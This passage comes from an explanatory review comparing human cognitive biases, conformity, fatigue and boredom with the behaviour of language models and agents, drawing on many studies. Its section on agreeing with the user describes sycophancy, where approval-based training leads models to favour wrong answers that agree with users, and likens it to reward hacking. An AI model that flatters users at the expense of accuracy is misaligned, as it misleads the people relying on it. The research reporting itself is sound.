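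All such results depend on the wording of the test. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models do not hold up.

### Errors that disappeared or reversed

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that language models began to make intuitive errors like this as they grew, and that the errors then mostly disappeared in ChatGPT. A model can learn from people's writing to avoid a mistake that people make, because the puzzle is usually printed with the right answer. The drop in errors therefore doesn't rule out imitation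 as the whole explanation, even though a better imitator of people might be expected to make more of them.

Popular myths about psychology may be another case. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) gave four models 50 false statements, such as that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. The models accepted 8 to 24 per cent of them, while people in earlier research accepted 51 to 63 per cent. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have been trained on more text refuting the myths than supporting them. However, all 50 statements were false, so a model that simply tended to answer "false" would also have done well. This is a real possibility, given the preference for "no" in Cheung and colleagues' experiments.

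Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that the trend depends on the type of question. They gave classic psychology problems to models from 2023 and 2024. In one pair of problems, people imagine receiving $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for sure and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. They then imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second, although both cases offer a choice between $1,500 for sure and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

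More advanced models answered more like people on six questions about preferences, including this one. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, and its successor, Claude 3 Opus, gave it to four. On ten questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, more advanced models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human approval made the models' preferences more human and that more data and computing power improved their beliefs, but they did not test either explanation.

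One might expect reasoning models to be less biased still. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 scenarios covering six biases. The scenarios came from a set of 30,000 tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, had written. Each scenario had one version with the biasing feature and one without, and the model chose an option on a numbered scale. Kraishan scored the difference as:

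bias = ± (average option with the feature − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction expected of people. If the average answer on an 11-option scale rises from 5 to 6.6 after the model reads a high anchor, the score is 0.16.

That is about the average score for anchoring, the only bias that clearly went in the human direction. Framing scored −0.34, which means it moved answers by more than three options on an 11-option scale, in the opposite direction from people. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, was also reversed on average, but the results varied too much across its five scenarios for a firm conclusion. The reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered immediately.

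Kraishan suggests that training on approval may have pushed the models past neutrality, and argues that a chance choice of scenarios would not have reversed a bias in all seven models. But every model received the same five scenarios for each bias, so an oddity in them, or a mistake about which direction of bias counted as human, could have affected all the models. The reversal needs to be confirmed with other material.

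A broader comparison also shows only partial resemblance. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 everyday reasoning experiments that had human results. The best model's average answers accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers on text questions. Answers from one half of the participants accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the other half's answers. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but they improved more slowly at this than at mathematics or programming.

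### Copying behaviour that the text calls a bias

If models learn biases from descriptions of people, research that exposes a bias could spread it. After testing GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that this happens, and that models copy human choices without working out what the choices mean.

In their first experiment, they invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They told the models that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a sure payment in one of the currencies. When the sure payment was 10, both options were worth the same, yet 37.5 per cent of the simulated participants took the payment in the currency people liked but not in the other. When it was 5, following people's taste meant giving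 up half the value, and only 17 per cent did so.

People might have had a good reason to prefer Tenits, so Yechiam and Tarabeih changed the examples. In the new ones, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, but their prompt also told the models that people "tend to treat them differently", which is a strong hint that people preferred one currency.

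Researchers next gave language models descriptions of an invented experiment on bets with an even chance of winning or losing. Models given a description of people who avoided losses became more averse to losses than models given a description of people who sought gains. The effect was about the same whether the description mentioned 43 participants or 10,583.

In the last experiment, the models read summaries of real research articles. Yechiam and Tarabeih say these articles explicitly describe loss aversion as a bias. Researchers measure loss aversion with λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. After reading a summary that reported an average λ of 1.96 in people, GPT-4o made choices that implied a λ of 1.79, so it would risk no more than about $3.35 for an even chance of winning $6. After a summary that reported a λ of 1.07, GPT-4o's λ was 1.04, and it would risk up to about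 $5.75. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. When GPT-4o read the full articles instead of the summaries, the difference was smaller but still clear.

This doesn't show that the models failed to understand the word "bias". Yechiam and Tarabeih told them to answer using only the information provided, nearly all of which was about how people choose. A model could reasonably have taken that instruction as a request to choose as people do.

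Mimicry also does not easily explain why GPT-4o's λ was only 1.09 when it was given no summary, since its training text surely included many descriptions of loss aversion. The experiments show that a model copies behaviour described in its context, but not how much it copies from its training text, which is what "inherited bias" usually means.

### Telling inheritance from a shared cause

Several kinds of test can separate the two explanations, because each explanation predicts a different result.

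| Test | If the model inherited the bias | If the bias has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of a familiar problem | It may disappear, if the model had memorised an answer | It should remain |
| Training text without the bias | It should disappear | It should remain |
| The same model before and after training on approval | It may appear only afterwards | It should be present before |
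| More computation for each answer | It need not change | It should shrink, if the cause is a lack of computation |

Using invented currencies such as Tenits creates a new version of a familiar problem, one whose answers no model could have memorised. A bias that persists in the new version may still come from people, because a model can learn general habits from them as well as particular answers.

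Changing the training text is a more decisive test. Koopman and Zuccon propose training OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data, on additional text that supports or refutes particular myths. If the model accepted a myth more after training on supporting text and less after training on refuting text, the text would be the cause. Removing a bias from the original training text would be harder, since anchoring, for example, could be present in any document where one number follows another.

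After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of instructions and good responses. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested which stage causes models' biases by swapping these examples between models. If the examples cause the biases, models that receive the same examples should develop similar biases. If the earlier training causes them, each model should keep its biases whichever examples it receives. The researchers concluded that the biases come mainly from the earlier training, and that the examples modify them. This narrows down the source but doesn't establish that models learned the biases from people, because a cause that people and models share could also produce a bias during the earlier training.

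Cheung and colleagues compared training stages and got a different result for moral advice. According to Dolan, they tested three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one trained further as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained to predict people's responses in psychological experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong preference for "no", so apparently neither text alone nor training on people's choices had produced these tendencies. Maier attributes them to developers' and users' ideas of how a good chatbot should behave. However, a model trained only to predict text is difficult to test, because it may continue a dilemma instead of answering it, and erratic answers could hide a bias.

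In Kraishan's experiment, which is relevant to the last row of the table, anchoring was as strong with the most reasoning as with none. Longer reasoning should have weakened it if models anchor because they stop adjusting early to save computation, as people seem to. Telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, which could be due to chance.

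This is weak evidence against the idea that these models anchor because they compute too little. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only about 600 tokens at the highest setting, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 at every setting that allowed reasoning. The models may also have used those tokens for something other than correcting the estimate. Another possible cause is that they treat the anchor as a clue, since a number in a question often is one.

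### Following the group and agreeing with the user

Schulz and Dayan expected machines to fall short in social matters. People care about how others fare, learn by imitation, catch each other's emotions and work out what others are thinking. Machines in 2020 mostly did none of this, and a program with no such tendencies has nothing to stop it from pursuing a goal, such as making paperclips, at the expense of everything else.

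Language models learn by imitating human writing, and they have picked up human social tendencies, at least in their behaviour. In Cheung and colleagues' experiments, they favoured sacrificing their own interests to help others more often than people did. But human social tendencies also cause errors, such as going along with a group that is wrong.

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with the actors in about 32 per cent of these trials, though the right answer was obvious. When a single ally gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5 per cent.

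In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) adapted the test for six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They first asked each model 100 times to fill the gap in a sentence, such as one about the "_____ destruction of the rainforest", and counted the words it used. They then gave the model four options: its most frequent answer, a competing word, and two words far from its most frequent answer in meaning. At first they presented these options without comment. Later they added a list of invented participants who had all chosen whichever of the first two words the model chose less often. The table shows how much ten such participants raised the share of each model's answers that matched theirs.

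| Competing word | Average increase |
|---|---|
| One the model often wrote itself | 49 percentage points |
| One it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| One it never wrote, with some of the same meaning | 24 points |
| One it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

All six models conformed. For words they often wrote themselves, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single participant produced an average increase of 22 points, and ten had little more effect than five.

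The last row is perhaps the closest to Asch's experiment, because the group's answer is furthest from the model's own. The models hardly moved toward it, while Asch's participants often gave way. The comparison is loose, since nobody gave people the same sentences and the models faced no actual group. Going along with the group is also hardly a mistake in this test, because every word was supposed to fit the gap, whereas Asch's question about lines had one right answer.

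Conforming when unsure may be good reasoning, since other people's answers are evidence. Suppose a model is undecided between two words, and each participant independently picks the better one 60 per cent of the time. If five participants agree on a word, the model should raise its probability that the word is better from 50 to 88 per cent. If the model had started at 1 per cent, it should raise that probability only to 7 per cent. Psychologists call this informational influence, and distinguish it from normative influence, which is the wish to fit in. People and models both have reason to learn from others when unsure, so this kind of conformity could have a shared cause. Models could also have learned it from text in which people agree with each other.

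Sycophancy, or putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, is easier to trace to people. Suppose raters approve of a correct answer that contradicts them 60 per cent of the time, and of a wrong answer that agrees with them 70 per cent of the time. Training on their approval then favours the wrong answer. As in reward hacking, the model is trained on a poor measure, in this case approval. Huang and colleagues cite research that attributes sycophancy to such training.

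In Koopman and Zuccon's experiment with the 50 myths, the models generally accepted the most myths when the user began with "I truly believe" and the fewest when the user claimed to be very sceptical. In another test, the researchers had a model write a passage in support of each myth, then supplied the passage as background information. This raised the share of myths accepted from 22 to 65 per cent for Llama 3.3 and from 8 to 51 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the passages argued against the myths, three of the four models accepted none. Llama 4 accepted only 4 per cent even with the supporting passages, so a language model need not be susceptible in this way.

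## Fatigue over long stretches of work

Language models often do worse as a session goes on, and some researchers now call this fatigue. Schulz and Dayan thought fatigue was one of the human flaws that machines escape. It seems the safest of their examples, since a pocket calculator adds just as well after hours of use. Whether the term "fatigue" fits language models depends on what tires people and what makes the models worse.

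### What tires people

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had volunteers watch a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank clock face, and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, then got only slightly worse over the remaining hour. Volunteers who rested for half an hour after each half-hour of watching did not get worse. A telephone message halfway through asking volunteers to do even better also restored performance for a time, so they had not simply lost the ability to notice the jumps.

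In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort reflects the brain's estimate of what a person gives up by continuing a task. A person can attend to only a few things at once, so watching a clock takes attention away from other things. On this opportunity-cost account, the feeling grows as the task becomes less worthwhile than the alternatives. The account fits the telephone call, because a request from the experimenter makes the task more worthwhile again.

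In a 2022 study, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues had 40 people work for just over six hours on either hard or easy versions of the same mental tasks. By the end of the day, the people doing the hard versions had shifted towards choosing rewards that came soon and took little effort. They also had more glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal, in a part of the prefrontal cortex. Wiehler and colleagues suggested a metabolic explanation, in which the brain has to keep glutamate from building up and this makes further mental control harder. The evidence is correlational, so the glutamate may accompany fatigue without causing it.

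If fatigue comes from a chemical that builds up in neurons, it belongs to Marr's implementation level, and machines made of silicon don't have it. If fatigue is instead a way of deciding when to switch tasks, any decision-maker with several things to do could have a use for it.

### What can change during a session

A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so it starts its millionth conversation in the same state as its first. Chance affects which words it produces, but does not make later conversations worse than earlier ones.

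Any decline within a session must therefore come from the context, which grows longer and may fill up with mistakes. An agent can also change its surroundings, for example by damaging a file it needs later, but this affects the model only through the text it then receives. Researchers can copy a failing model's context, edit it and run the model again, whereas Mackworth could not test a volunteer in the second hour of a watch without having them complete the first.

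### Failing without tiring

Poor results on long tasks are not enough to show fatigue. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*, which falls to one half at:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Step accuracy | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
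| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

This model has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, is the same at the 600th step as at the first. As a worker tires, that chance rises.

To tell a steady error rate from a rising one, an observer has to look at the tasks that are still free of errors. Suppose two workers each start 100 tasks with a 1 per cent chance of error per step. After 50 steps, each has about 60 tasks intact. Over the next 50 steps, the steady worker keeps about 60 per cent of those intact, while the other keeps only 36 per cent if their chance of error has doubled.

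### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord looked for a constant hazard rate in real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and rated each agent by its 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

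If the hazard rate is constant, this horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. Ord found that this rule fitted METR's data fairly well. The fit would make sense if a long task is a series of steps and failing any one ends the attempt. He took it to suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes, but called the results "merely suggestive".

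METR's own figures already fit the rule imperfectly. Under a constant hazard rate, the task length an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should be about 3.1 times shorter than the length it completes half the time. METR found it to be four to six times shorter, so agents failed at short tasks more often than a half-life would predict.

In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change:

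chance of success = exp(−(*t* / *s*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *s* sets the scale, and *k* determines how the hazard rate changes. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is larger and falls if it is smaller. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated *k* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With a *k* of 0.7, an agent should complete 32 per cent of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 65 per cent of tasks half as long, compared with 25 and 71 per cent at a constant rate. Ord withdrew his constant-rate model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). On this reading, the risk of failing at any given moment falls as a task goes on, for both people and machines, whereas fatigue would make it rise.

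Zhao objects that the curve cannot support this reading either, because some tasks are harder than others. For example, an agent could have a constant half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest.

| Hour of work | Share of surviving attempts that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 12% |

The overall failure rate seems to fall over time, although it stays constant for each task, because attempts at hard tasks fail early and most of the remaining attempts are at easy ones. The overall rate could fall even if the rate within each task were rising.

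If the hazard rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. If the rate rises, succeeding at the two-hour task is less likely, because the risk of failure is higher in the second hour. Zhao made this comparison using two sets of METR data. For a typical leading model in the newer set, succeeding twice at a one-hour task was about as likely as succeeding once at an 86-minute task, which points to a rising rate. The evidence for a rising rate was strongest for the five leading models in the older set. In the newer set, it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate.

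Even the clearest of these results has another possible explanation. Zhao assumes that a task's difficulty does not depend on its length, so a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are also harder from the start, agents will fail at them more often even if they don't get worse as they work. Zhao concludes that settling this requires observing the same task at several lengths.

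*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 attempts at artificial tasks of adjustable length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a steady proportional decline in accuracy as tasks got longer, which a constant hazard rate would produce. In the others, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. But the analysis compared only three curve shapes, so a slightly rising hazard rate could have looked constant.

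### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual steps. Each model was given a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

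Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake could not count twice. The drop in accuracy therefore meant that the hazard rate was rising. They considered two possible reasons, that the text was getting longer and that it contained more of the model's own mistakes.

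To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, planted a chosen share of errors among them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone did some harm. At the same length, accuracy fell further as more errors were planted, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models, with over 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but planted errors made them worse too.

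Self-conditioning is a plausible result of learning to predict text. A document full of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums, and a model trained to continue documents may do the same. Theories of human fatigue don't include this cause. Sinha and colleagues contrast the models with people, who they say usually improve at a task with practice. But they tested no people, and Mackworth's volunteers got worse.

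The effect also disappeared in reasoning models. When Qwen3 models wrote out intermediate steps, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, and the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. But telling models to check their previous total helped only some of them, and only at first, because the checking filled up the context and produced errors of its own.

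Another test gave the models many words at once and asked only for the final sum. Without intermediate steps, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers. The table shows the longest list that some 2025 reasoning models could add correctly at least 80 per cent of the time.

| Model | Numbers added |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

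If the hazard rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Few people could add two thousand numbers in their heads with so few errors. But GPT-5 received these lists in a single turn, so the test doesn't measure self-conditioning over many turns.

Self-conditioning may still matter in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read agents' failed attempts at three published tests and judged that 20 to 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept building on an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

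### A decline in one skill but not another

A tired person tends to get worse at many things at once. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested whether a model does too. Qwen3-8B, working without intermediate reasoning, received records over 400 steps, each containing a code and two numbers. It had to count the records, add the two numbers, and report any code that had already appeared.

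The model never lost count in 8,000 steps, and its addition stayed roughly stable, but its hazard rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2 per cent per step in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second. Codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to recognise late in the session than early on. The late errors came from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats, and from codes that had appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier. Gaps that long could only occur late in the session. Interference is a better explanation than fatigue, because the model had more codes to keep apart by then.

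Serval also added 10 to a number the model had written in each of 20 runs, and the model carried on counting from the wrong number every time. When a line with the correct count preceded each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs, without a rest period.

### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, set out to measure fatigue inside a model as it writes. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

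Fatigue Index = 0.40 × loss of attention to the prompt + 0.35 × abnormal uncertainty + 0.25 × drift

Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next word, and it counts as abnormal outside a fixed range. A very low value often means that the model is repeating itself. Drift is how far the model's internal activity has moved from its state at the end of the prompt, the text the model received at the start.

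Marwah and colleagues studied nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but took most of their measurements from one small model, OPT-2.7B. Across 27,405 texts, the index correlated with the amount of repetition at 0.82 to 0.86. On one set of questions, it ranked a highly repetitive text above a less repetitive one about 98 per cent of the time. Uncertainty alone did so 95 per cent of the time, so combining the signals added little. Attention to the prompt, which has the largest weight in the index, did so only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

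These results have little to do with long stretches of work. No text was longer than 120 tokens, about a paragraph, and the index rose most steeply within the first five tokens, much sooner than a person would tire. Part of the rise is built into the measure, because attention is shared among more words as the text grows, leaving less for the prompt. Repetition also tends to lower uncertainty, so the index partly measures the repetition it is supposed to predict.

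Marwah and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They claim only to detect repetitive text, not false statements or neglected instructions, and they call "cognitive fatigue" a deliberate analogy. At best, their measure is a useful warning signal for small models, and its name implies more than the evidence supports.

### Shorter responses after hours of engineering

*Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about long stretches of work. Li and colleagues had agents based on six current or recent models compete in 75 machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. Each agent had up to six hours per contest to write programs, train them and improve the results. The researchers used the average number of tokens per response as a rough measure of how hard an agent was reasoning.

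| Model | Hours 0–2 | Hours 3–5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,008 | 555 | −45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 658 | 389 | −41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,138 | 696 | −38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 337 | 214 | −36.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 586 | 390 | −33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 682 | 479 | −29.8% |

Li and colleagues then had two different models take turns of at most five experiments each. The agents shared their files, but each turn started with an empty context. Over the same hours, the alternating agents kept 86.4 per cent of their initial response length, compared with 60.7 per cent for the same models working alone. They also did better in the contests. When Claude Opus 5 went first, it and GPT-5.6 Sol earned a medal in 78.2 per cent of them, while the better of the two alone earned one in 72.4 per cent.

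The drop in length is consistent across models, but it does not show that they were reasoning less well. An agent may write long responses while it designs a program and short ones while it adjusts settings and waits for results. It may also have fewer ideas left to try and so less to write about, as even a rested person would after finding nearly all the improvements in a program. On average, the first experiment in a session produced 63 per cent of the session's total improvement, and the first five produced 98 per cent.

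Still, the agents had a good deal of room to improve after two hours, when the pair that started with Claude had medals in 57 per cent of the contests. The alternating agents also kept writing long responses even though their programs were, if anything, already better. But an agent that takes over has to work out what the previous one did, which takes words, and a different model brings different ideas. Either could keep the responses long even if starting with an empty context did not affect the quality of reasoning.

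Li and colleagues changed the model and the context together, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. A better test would be to stop one agent after three hours and give its files to a fresh copy of the same model. If the copy wrote long responses and found new improvements, the old context was limiting the first agent. If the copy also soon stopped finding improvements, the problem was a lack of ideas.

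Their other experiments suggest that more frequent resets are not better. When GPT-5.6 Sol went first and alternated with the weaker Kimi K3, the share of contests that ended in a medal depended on how many experiments each turn allowed.

| Arrangement | Contests with a medal |
|---|---|
| At most 1 experiment per turn | 65.3% |
| At most 3 per turn | 66.7% |
| At most 5 per turn | 70.7% |
| No limit | 77.3% |
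| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 68.0% |

With no limit, GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 80 per cent of the time, and in 56 of the 75 contests Kimi K3 had not responded by the last 15 minutes. Alternation can therefore explain little of the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Much of that lead may be chance, since most of these figures come from a single run. When Kimi K3 went first, the arrangement with no limit did worst, at 56.0 per cent, and a limit of five raised this to 66.7 per cent. The results seem to depend at least as much on how long the stronger model worked as on how often a model started fresh.

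### Is a fresh context like rest?

Rest can improve a person's later work, and clearing the context can improve a model's. Rest takes time and the person keeps their memories, whereas clearing the context takes no time and helps only by removing text. If a model stops overnight and resumes with the same context, it continues as it would have without the break.

In *Chatsparent*, Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) offer several remedies for a rising Fatigue Index, such as reinserting the original prompt or rebuilding the context from the prompt and the most recent text. Even their "pause" adds a short check to the text every 30 tokens instead of leaving the model idle. On the one question they report, the remedies lowered the index from 0.36 to between 0.31 and 0.34. They give no figures on whether the answer improved, and one remedy directly adjusts the uncertainty that the index measures.

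These remedies most resemble Mackworth's telephone call, which changed what the volunteer had just heard without giving any rest. A full reset is more like a change of shift, in which a colleague without the first worker's bad habits takes over but knows only what is in the files.

A reset could therefore do harm. The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* points out that if the hazard rate falls during a task, each fresh agent starts again at the high initial rate. This is a disadvantage only if the rate falls because the agent has learned something during the session, not if it only seems to fall because hard tasks fail early, as in Zhao's explanation.

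How much a reset harms performance depends on how much of the past the task requires. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by keeping only the most recent turns in the context, which worked because the task required only the latest total. The same method would fail on Serval's task, because a model that kept only the last 100 records could not recognise a code from 150 records ago, even if its context contained no errors.

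## Boredom, curiosity and getting stuck

A fresh start helps only if something first determines that the current attempt is no longer worth continuing. Boredom seems to help people make that judgment. A machine that doesn't get bored may therefore lack something useful, although Schulz and Dayan listed boredom among the flaws that machines don't have.

### What makes a task boring

In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016), Geana, Wilson and colleagues tested whether boredom depends on how much a person can still learn. They had 25 students guess numbers between 0 and 100, with more points for closer guesses. In some games the numbers clustered around a value that the students could learn. In others the screen showed each number before the guess, which left nothing to learn. In the rest every number was equally likely, so nobody could learn to predict them.

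The students found the games with visible numbers most boring, the random games less boring, and the learnable games least boring. Another 20 students, who could switch to a new game at any time, stayed longest in the learnable games. None of them played a game with visible numbers to the end, even though they could get a perfect score on every guess and would probably earn less in the next game.

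In the last experiment, 40 students played the same game of choosing between two uncertain payoffs, but expected different tasks afterwards. Those expecting to watch an interesting video rated the game as more boring than those expecting to count the words in an article about mathematical typography. Each group had only about ten students, but the result fits the opportunity-cost account of effort. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) applies that account to both fatigue and boredom.

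*Same Same but Different* (Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli) proposes instead that people get bored when rewards no longer differ from what they expect. This explains why the visible numbers were so dull. It explains less well why students found the random games more boring than the learnable ones, since the random games' scores stayed unpredictable. Under both accounts, boredom drives people to explore. *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) describes three experiments in which bored people were more likely to choose something new, even if it was unpleasant.

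### When to leave

According to the biologist Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, an animal that is using up a patch of food should leave when the patch's yield falls to the average it could get elsewhere, counting the time it takes to move. Geana and colleagues see a parallel in the search for information.

Suppose a source yields 10 units of information in the first hour, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, and the yield keeps halving. The alternatives average 3 units an hour.

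| Hour | Yield of the source | Total for an agent that stays | Total for one that leaves after hour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 18.8 | 21 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 19.9 | 33 |

The agent should leave after the second hour, because the third would yield less than the alternatives. An agent that only checks whether the source still yields something will never leave, and will never collect more than 20 units. If the alternatives averaged 6 units, the agent should leave after one hour, even though the source would be the same. The students who were looking forward to the video were in a similar position.

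### Curiosity as a reward

Reinforcement learners have trouble with tasks that seldom give a reward, such as a maze that pays only at the exit. Designers therefore often add a bonus for curiosity, which in a common version is the error in predicting the next observation:

bonus = (predicted observation − actual observation)²

The agent has a simple counterpart to boredom. As its predictions improve, a familiar place yields a smaller and smaller bonus, so other places become more attractive.

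In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone, without showing them the score. One version scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, which creates patterns that are hard to predict. Losing the last life brings back the intact wall, which the agent has already seen many times, so the agent learned to stay alive. In a few games, however, curious agents did worse than random play.

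### The noisy television

More experience reduces prediction errors that come from ignorance but not those that come from chance, and the bonus rewards both kinds. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze with a television that the agent could control. The agent could not predict the random pictures, so it could keep earning the bonus from them without getting further through the maze. The television greatly slowed learning, though some agents still learned to reach the goal after long training.

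Suppose a corridor always displays the number 3, while a television displays 1 or −1 at random. The agent first predicts 0 for both. Each visit halves its error about the corridor, but 0 remains its best guess for the television.

| Visit | Bonus in the corridor | Bonus at the television | Improvement in the corridor | Improvement at the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 1 | – | – |
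| 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 6.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 |

From the third visit on, an agent that seeks surprise gets more reward from the television, while an agent rewarded for learning progress, the improvement in its predictions, never has a reason to watch it. *Subjective functions* (2025) traces this kind of reward back at least to an agent that Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed in 2007.

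Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, turned learning progress into a bonus with two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts the error the first would have made before its latest update. The bonus is this predicted error minus the first network's error after the update. Their agents explored more of a noisy maze than agents with other bonuses and scored higher in Atari games. Other remedies try to estimate how much of the error is due to chance and subtract it, but many need a lot of data to work. Hou, An and Du still describe the noisy television as an open problem.

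### Do people watch the television too?

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trap built for people. The 57 participants moved through a network of 61 images and had to find a prize five times. They knew that there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each participant could reach only one. Fifty of the images formed a region where most choices led to another image at random.

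The participants who had found the 2-franc prize had the most reason to hope for a better one. They kept exploring the random region, and their searches got no shorter from the second round to the fifth. An agent that seeks information would eventually have stopped exploring it. Most participants could draw most of the route to the prize afterwards, so ignorance of the layout doesn't explain the continued exploration. Even some who had found the 4-franc prize went on exploring.

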